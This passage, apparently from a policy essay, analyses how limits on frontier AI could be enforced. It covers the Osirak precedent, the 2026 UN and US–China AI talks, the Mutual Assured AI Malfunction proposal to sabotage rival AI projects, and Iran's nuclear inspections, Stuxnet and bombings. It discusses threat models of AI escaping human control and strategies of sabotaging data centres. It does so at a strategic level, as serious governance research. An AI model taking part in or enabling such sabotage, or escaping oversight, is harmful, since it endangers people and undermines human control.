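The Council has ruled on a case with much the same structure. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel said Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs. It also argued that this was the last chance to destroy it safely, because the reactor would soon start operating and an attack after that could spread radiation over Baghdad. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty or opened its own nuclear programme to inspection.

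Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It recognised Iraq's right to compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room for a later attacker to argue that it had.

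The resolution contained no sanctions, because the United States would have vetoed them, and Iraq never received compensation. The Council didn't condemn Israel for bombing a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States have since attacked nuclear sites in Iran. A government with an ally among the Council's permanent members can therefore expect little punishment for an illegal strike beyond some embarrassment. But such strikes have not made preventive bombing legal, since few governments defend a general right to it, knowing that their enemies could use it too.

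Osirak is also weak evidence that such strikes work. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined weapons programme.

Under the law of self-defence, the legality of a strike depends on whether an attack is about to happen, not on how many deaths the strike might prevent on average. If the danger of extinction is high enough, that test gives the wrong answer. But a rule that let governments bomb on their own estimates of the danger would permit many wars over harmless data centres.

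### What governments and companies asked for in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France called the meeting and argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which would make it a matter of international security. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the arrival of atomic energy and called for international regulation.

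The invited experts asked for less than Baruch had. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, and for secure channels for sharing news of threats. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it under control.

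Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went furthest towards a treaty. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check one another's commitments. He also wanted common tests for loss of control. These proposals would not give anyone the power to close a data centre, but they would produce shared evidence, which the Security Council would need before it could call a particular training run a threat to the peace.

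The American government opposed even a gradual move in that direction. Its representative, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The administration does accept some cooperation. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described talks with other countries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to infrastructure.

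China took the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for an early global framework with broad support, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China had promoted.

But Fu also insisted that each country may choose its own AI technology, and he attacked exclusive groups that force others to take sides. A government that holds this view may welcome UN standards and still veto a UN order to switch off a cluster. China's position would be easier than the American one to reconcile with compute enforcement, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the speeches.

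### The incident channel

Two days after the Council met, the United States and China announced a much smaller agreement. The White House said they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and would create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's statement was nearly identical but used the term AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

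Nobody explained the channel's purpose in detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, public statements still didn't show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

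Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that the two leaders had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

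The Chinese account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. At the end of the month, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

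The November exchange produced a principle about weapons but no published rule about training runs, inspections or undeclared clusters. The principle wouldn't prevent an air strike on a data centre, since a person would order the strike. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI, so an American vote for a binding Council resolution is hard to imagine for now.

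The channel could still matter if one country found a suspicious cluster in the other, because it could ask about the cluster before acting. A government that had such a channel and bombed without using it would struggle to claim that it had no choice of means, and would be open to the criticism Kirkpatrick made of Israel.

### The six questions

The answers depend on which authority a government relies on.

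| Question | A government at home | The Security Council | A state claiming self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it? | Voters, through their representatives, in a democracy; the owner may not have | Every UN member, by joining the UN | Not the target |
| Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? | An agency, and then a court | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member against | The attacker, though others may judge it afterwards |
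| Who acts? | Police and officials | Every state for sanctions, volunteers for force | The attacker and any allies |
| Could one actor do it alone? | Yes, within its borders | No, but any of five can prevent it | Yes, if it is strong enough |
| Does it reach those who refused? | Anyone in the country | Most states, but not the permanent members or those they protect | Any state too weak to deter the attack |
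| Can it be undone? | A court can return seized chips, but not a destroyed model | Ending open-ended sanctions takes another vote, which any of the five can veto | Only by paying for the damage, which Israel never did for Osirak |

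## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which might get everyone killed. AI projects are also easy to disrupt, because they depend on huge data centres and poorly guarded laboratories. Each power can therefore threaten to wreck the others' projects without a treaty or a Security Council vote, and that threat should discourage all of them from trying to build superintelligence alone.

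The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would have enough left to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state attacks an AI project before it is finished rather than waiting to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay published by the research institute RAND in early 2026, objects that this reverses MAD's logic, since the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to earlier critics, say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI, not the nuclear comparison. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can verify one another's conduct.

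### The ladder

MAIM has an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. It starts with spying on the rival's project, then moves to covert cyberattacks, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that climbing gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder step was enough.

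Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways to keep sabotage from escalating into war. States would explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general one. They would build AI data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They would also open their projects to some inspection, so that rivals could tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre running chatbots.

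Under MAIM, states are also supposed to avoid hardening their AI projects too much against sabotage. An AI company would leave its servers within reach of foreign hackers so that the hackers' governments feel safe. This is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter may also be open to other thieves.

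### Three claims and a 25% chance

In December 2025, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* broke the argument into three claims. It assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China has to respond, though the reasoning would be much the same if the roles were reversed. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME article in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented their idea to the public, uses a scenario in which China is ahead.

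1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Either the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power.
2. In that case, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States won't build superintelligence alone. That is a prediction. The proposal also contains a recommendation, that people should try to bring such a stand-off about because the safest likely route to superintelligence is for both countries to advance slowly together under threat of sabotage. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true. The prediction then has a probability of

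0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a result that depends on several fairly likely steps can itself be unlikely. The figure may be somewhat too low, because the second claim counts only attacks that happen. If the United States never started racing because it expected to be attacked, deterrence would have worked without any sabotage.

### Would China expect to lose everything?

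In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney noted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal American models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming through what Hendrycks calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one.

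Even then, China would still have nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of them, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. How much this matters can be seen from a simple model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose a state could win a prize worth V by disarming its rival, would succeed with probability π, and would suffer damage D from retaliation if it failed. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt itself, attacking pays only if

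V > D × (1 − π) ÷ π.

A gamble with a 10% chance of success breaks even only if the prize is worth nine times the damage from failure, but with a 90% chance the prize need only be worth a ninth of the damage. The paper assumes that whoever loses the race to AGI will be unable to retaliate, so the restraint that kept the nuclear peace disappears. If dozens of Chinese warheads would survive an American strike, that assumption is wrong, and China has much less reason to attack American data centres.

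China's leaders might still be afraid, and their fear could start a war whether or not it was justified. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes them less likely to fight over it. Mazarr likewise cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He agrees, because he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others, although a recursion would seriously challenge that view.

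The United States could also try to reassure China. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless, because no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, agree that a promise is hard to believe when breaking it would bring enormous gains and a later president may want different things. But they point out that China doesn't need complete reassurance. To fear the worst, China has to believe that total dominance is technically possible, that the United States is on course for it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the danger would be 12.5%. If American restraint halved the last of the three probabilities, the danger would fall to about 6%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. One measure they discuss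 is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI behaves.

### Could it see the moment coming?

No event as visible as a nuclear launch marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, think it was a dangerous project, and attack. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm. He points to DeepSeek-R1, which senior American officials admitted had surprised them.

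The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a more recent example. It began in early 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. A government with good spies may have known sooner than one that relied on public evidence.

Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a red line that rivals can state clearly, monitor and not get round. He thinks fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late. AI already helps researchers and will help a little more with each model, so the leading state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He also finds the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival open its laboratories, but a state can't know when to carry out the threat until it has seen inside them.

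Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that a line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. If warnings fail, an early, mild attack can show that a state has gone too far.

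Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American threat, from the 2018 review of nuclear policy, to argue the opposite. They say China might not dare to hack an American AI project if the response could be nuclear. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but here the threat would deter the saboteurs.

Using attacks as messages also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, in the same reply, that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it, since the project suffers either way. The victim of an anonymous attack can't tell whose red line it has crossed. It may mistake the attack for an accident, or the United States may blame China for something Russia did.

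Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for leading models. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach by limiting chips and training runs. Satellites and sales records make such a line far easier to monitor, but defending it would mean attacking hardware long before anybody had used it for anything dangerous.

### Would the delay be long enough?

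Whether sabotage works depends on how long a delay it causes. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They think powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and says neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. The chip supply seems a more promising target for causing a long delay, but much of it is in Taiwan, where an attack could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

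Milder sabotage may cause only a small setback, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going, but more slowly. He had never seen a game in which hacking, spying or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He admits that games aren't strong evidence about war, but they do show a weakness in the plan.

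Mutual sabotage narrows the gap between two rivals only if it delays the leader more. Suppose the United States needs 12 more months to reach superintelligence and China needs 18. If China sabotages the American project and delays it by six months, the two finish together. If each side instead halves the other's speed, the United States finishes after 24 months and China after 36, so the American lead doubles to a year. Everyone gains time to work on safety or negotiate, but China, which feared being left behind, is now further behind.

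Abecassis concludes that sabotage would delay a determined state but not stop it, and that a delay is a small penalty compared with the prospect of ruling the world. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten things it values more than its data centres. That would make MAIM much more dangerous, because the rivals would then be threatening general war instead of the loss of one project.

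In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. A state that insists on racing will have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which leaves less for research. They also think a state that hardens its project and ignores warnings confirms its hostile intentions, so others could justifiably consider stronger measures.

That inference seems unsafe. A company may harden its data centres against criminals, and a government may only want to make sabotage pointless. To keep the peace, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, and promising not to attack the other side's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to get through a dangerous period. If the US followed the RAND researchers' advice while China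 followed Hendrycks's, China would see every new bunker as evidence of a bid for dominance. But the RAND approach also has a serious gap, because better-protected AI projects would be harder to stop if they were about to lose control of their AI, and Frelinger and Mueller don't aim to slow progress.

### Who backs down?

Delaney thinks the United States would probably give way in the end, because American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A settlement would be easier if China offered to limit its own AI too. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke escalation. Washington might also think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing, or it might regard any concession as giving in to blackmail.

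China might back down first. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres and promises massive retaliation for sabotage. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they think a visible intelligence explosion might make leaders as reckless as American leaders were in 1962, when they risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

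Researchers have no comparable case from which to calculate the risk of a preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would make such a war more or less likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of a very wide range of estimates, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end.

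Game theory doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on what winning is worth. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), both countries grow most if they cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons or the chance of a first strike to the model makes matters worse, while adding dangers that both sides share, such as AI escaping control, can make cooperation possible.

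The reason is the same as in the earlier model of two states that had agreed to restrict AI. If the race is likely enough to end in catastrophe, even a state sure to win would prefer to hold back, provided it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, along with Young, with describing the race as a problem of trust. On this view, MAIM's inspections could help a great deal, but its sabotage could destroy the trust both sides need.

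### Is power shared among rivals distributed power?

MAIM divides the ability to stop an AI project among several states, and none of them can use it without fearing the others. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore see it as a defence of the balance of power. In 2025, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues described sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reject that description and argue that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, while the saboteur is only defending itself. Their argument is strongest if the project is a bid for dominance. But the saboteur alone decides whether it is, and international law would require much more than suspicion before allowing a strike.

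MAIM also makes mistaken attacks more likely than a joint decision would, because any rival can attack without another's permission. In the earlier example of five states with keys to a network of weapons, false alarms led to far more strikes when any one state could fire than when three had to agree. If just two states are watching, and each independently mistakes an innocent project for a threat one time in ten, the chance that at least one would wrongly attack is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Fear of retaliation should make both more careful, but it will also make them hesitate when the danger is real.

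MAIM relies on states being able to sabotage AI projects in each other's territory, so it is neither distributed defence in Buterin's sense nor a pivotal process in Critch's. Most countries have little ability to carry out such sabotage. A great power might hesitate to sabotage another great power's project, but it would have far less to fear from a middle-sized country with one large data centre.

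Whether an attack would amount to an attempted pivotal act depends largely on what the attacker does with its own AI. If China wrecked the American projects and kept building, it would be trying to remove everyone else's dangerous AI and keep its own. If it stopped too, it would be unilaterally enforcing a limit that it also accepted. Delaney suggests Russia has more reason than China to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI, so Russia might be content to hold everyone back. Any of these attacks would still fall short of a pivotal act if the victim could rebuild.

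MAIM's supporters hope that such attacks will rarely be needed because the threat of them will lead to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't open their data centres to inspectors without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would provide one. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 would be a natural place to start discussing red lines. But threats can drive projects into hiding, and Abecassis warns that states would have to examine very carefully any transparency won by coercion. The hope seems reasonable if the threats stay in the background while both sides negotiate limits that apply equally, but much weaker once the attacks begin.

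An agreement would also need to cover more than the balance between the two countries. If their AI systems remained about equally capable, neither country would have much reason to fear domination, and both could go on to build superintelligence. Their safety would then depend on having solved alignment in whatever extra time MAIM had given them. Hendrycks and Khoja do count loss of control as a reason for sabotage, and say a reckless recursion would alarm even allies. But a government running its own recursion may be slow to admit that its rival's is too dangerous to allow.

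### The six questions

1. Who agreed to it? Nobody has. A state that publishes its escalation ladder is announcing what it will do, and its rivals don't have to accept it. They might come to tolerate some of the lower rungs, as the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated a certain amount of spying.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? Each rival decides for itself, mostly on secret evidence, and there may not be a rule to break. Talks could make the red lines clearer, but no court or council would check whether a project had crossed one.

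3. Who acts? The state that made the accusation does, with its own spies, hackers or armed forces. MIRI's draft treaty at least has a council to review an attack afterwards.

4. Could one actor do it alone? Yes, if it has the means, which probably limits serious attacks on a superpower to a handful of states. The main restraint is what the victim might do in return.

5. Does it reach those who refused? MAIM has no members, so everybody is in the position of a non-party. In practice it reaches weak states more easily than strong ones, although the strong ones are likelier to build superintelligence first.

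6. Can it be undone? Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and both sides can call off a campaign of covert sabotage without admitting that it happened. Nobody can call back a missile, and a government that has publicly promised to strike may feel it has to go through with it.

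## Iran's nuclear programme: inspection, sabotage and bombing of one target

No government is known to have sabotaged or bombed a foreign data centre to stop a training run, so predictions about how the target would respond must rely on other cases. Iran's nuclear programme is the most useful one because foreign governments have tried agreed inspection, covert sabotage and open bombing on it within two decades.

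All three methods targeted enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, most power stations need less than 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. Governments judge the danger partly by "breakout time", which is how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb:

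breakout time = enrichment work left to do ÷ work the centrifuges do per day

Turning the uranium into a bomb would take longer. Breakout time falls when a country installs more centrifuges or stockpiles partly enriched uranium, because most of the enrichment work comes early. Enriching uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

### Inspection: the 2015 deal

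In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which it was allowed to use only 5,060 for enriching uranium. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of that enriched uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

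The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could monitor Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge-part workshops as well as its enrichment plants, so Iran would have needed a secret version of the whole supply chain to cheat. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this monitoring at €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of 400 H100 AI chips.

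If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, the dispute had to end within 24 days. An eight-member commission could order access by five votes, so the Americans and Europeans together could outvote Iran, Russia and China. If one of the parties to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia couldn't use its own veto to protect Iran. In 1946 Baruch had failed to get the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment. Russia and China accepted this way round theirs, probably because it applied only to Iran.

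Inspectors monitored the deal from January 2016, and Iran kept to the main limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began to restore American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then abandoned them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the breakout time was probably less than a week.

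The limits were temporary, as critics said, but the deal collapsed long before they expired. It collapsed because the United States, its strongest member, left in 2018, which no inspection could have prevented. MIRI's draft treaty would require a departing member to hand over its chips, but probably no one could have forced the United States to hand over anything when it left the Iran deal.

### Sabotage: Stuxnet and later attacks

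Stuxnet was a malicious computer program, discovered in 2010, that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant fail. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The institute based this on IAEA inspectors' records of Iran removing about that many in late 2009 and early 2010. But the inspectors did not record why the machines were removed, and Iran's early centrifuges often broke without sabotage.

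People disagree even more about the delay. American officials told the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger in 2012 that Stuxnet had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that it had done little to slow the programme. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from about 1.8 tonnes to 3.2 tonnes in the year to November 2010, during or soon after the attack.

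A rough calculation supports the sceptics. A plant missing a ninth of its machines for a year loses about six weeks of work. To delay the programme by 18 months, Stuxnet would have had to do most of its damage indirectly, for instance by making engineers afraid to install new machines or run existing ones at full speed. That is possible, since output might have grown faster without the attack, but Iran still went from about 9,000 to 19,000 centrifuges by the time it froze expansion in late 2013.

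Stuxnet did little harm to inspection. Iran kept admitting IAEA inspectors, which is why outsiders can estimate the losses. Later covert attacks did more harm. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and within days Iran's parliament passed the law that ended the extra inspections. After an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. Two months later an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed an IAEA camera. Iran kept inspectors from installing new cameras for about six months while it investigated whether the saboteurs had used the old ones.

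The attacks only partly explain these steps. American sanctions also gave Iran a motive for all of them, and it retaliated against criticism as well as sabotage and bombing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran responded to a critical resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. But supporters of MAIM expect the danger of sabotage to persuade states to open their data centres, and Iran mostly responded to sabotage by expanding its programme and letting inspectors see less of it.

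### Force: June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the inspectors never went. The United States struck three sites on 22 June, and the bombing ended two days later.

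The bombing did far more physical damage than Stuxnet. Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges in its three working enrichment plants. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the bombing had extensively damaged the two plants at Natanz and very significantly damaged the third, under a mountain at Fordow. Bombs also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports the same Washington institute's view that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

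Estimates of the delay differed as widely as they had over Stuxnet. American officials estimated about two years, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a few months in an early assessment that leaked. The delay depends largely on what happened to the enriched uranium, because a country with a stock at 60% could finish enriching it in a small plant with a few hundred modern centrifuges.

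Just before the attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60%, by the IAEA's estimate. Inspectors count 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the stock would be enough for

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs.

On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that the country would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Iran has never said what happened to the stock. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, and diplomats thought much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. That month the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance.

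By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in late August (IAEA, 2026), and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for the remaining inspections. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). But the next day the agency's board passed another resolution, demanding regular reports on the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

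### Force: the war of 2026

In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after the second meeting. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports. The war's aims were much wider than those of the 2025 bombing, and the known enrichment plants were already in ruins. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists fresh damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

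In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States, in return, to waive its sanctions but not end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Fighting resumed in July. By late November the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

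Inspectors now see almost nothing of Iran's nuclear programme. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they visited only Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA still doesn't know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA calls losing track of material for this long a loss of "continuity of knowledge" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Finding some of the uranium later won't fully repair the loss, because Iran could have enriched or moved the rest in the meantime.

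Iran told the IAEA in February that normal inspection was "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it was under threat. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this sort of answer "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. They have a good case, since the inspection agreement is still in force and Iran was hiding things long before anyone bombed it. But Iran's worry has some basis. Even a government that didn't want a nuclear weapon would hesitate to tell inspectors where its uranium was, because their report would go to a board on which the United States sits, and the site might then be bombed.

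### What each method achieved

| Period | Breakout time | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months | Declared nuclear sites |
| Under the deal, 2016–2019 | About a year | The same, plus mines and centrifuge workshops |
| May 2025 | Probably under a week | Declared nuclear sites, but no longer the workshops |
| Late 2026 | Unknown | One power station |

Inspection has the best record of the three, but the comparison isn't fair. The deal followed years of sanctions, several threats of Israeli bombing and Stuxnet itself, and a supporter of force could argue that Iran would never have signed without them. The sanctions probably mattered a good deal. Stuxnet is harder to credit, since Iran roughly doubled its centrifuges afterwards. By the time of the bombing, the programme had grown for six years after the deal began to fail, so it was a much harder problem than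 the one inspectors had in 2016.

The bombing also probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, which was a week or less in May 2025, but nobody outside Iran can say by how much. That uncertainty gives a frightened enemy government a reason to attack again, and the second attack came eight months after the first, with the uranium still missing. Under the deal, an American president could be fairly confident of having most of a year to respond to a breakout.

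### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

In some respects, force looks more promising against AI than it was against Iran. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year needs a few hundred kilowatts at most, and Iran could put one under a mountain. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW including cooling, and the cooling equipment stands in the open. AI chips are also harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran makes its own centrifuges, while most countries would have to buy new chips from the same few suppliers, who could refuse. A strike on a data centre in Malaysia might therefore cause a longer delay than the strike on Natanz, but a strike on one in China would cause a shorter delay because Huawei would sell the owner more chips.

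Chips are easier to move, though. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 of the chips weigh

10,000 ÷ 8 × 130 kg ≈ 160 tonnes,

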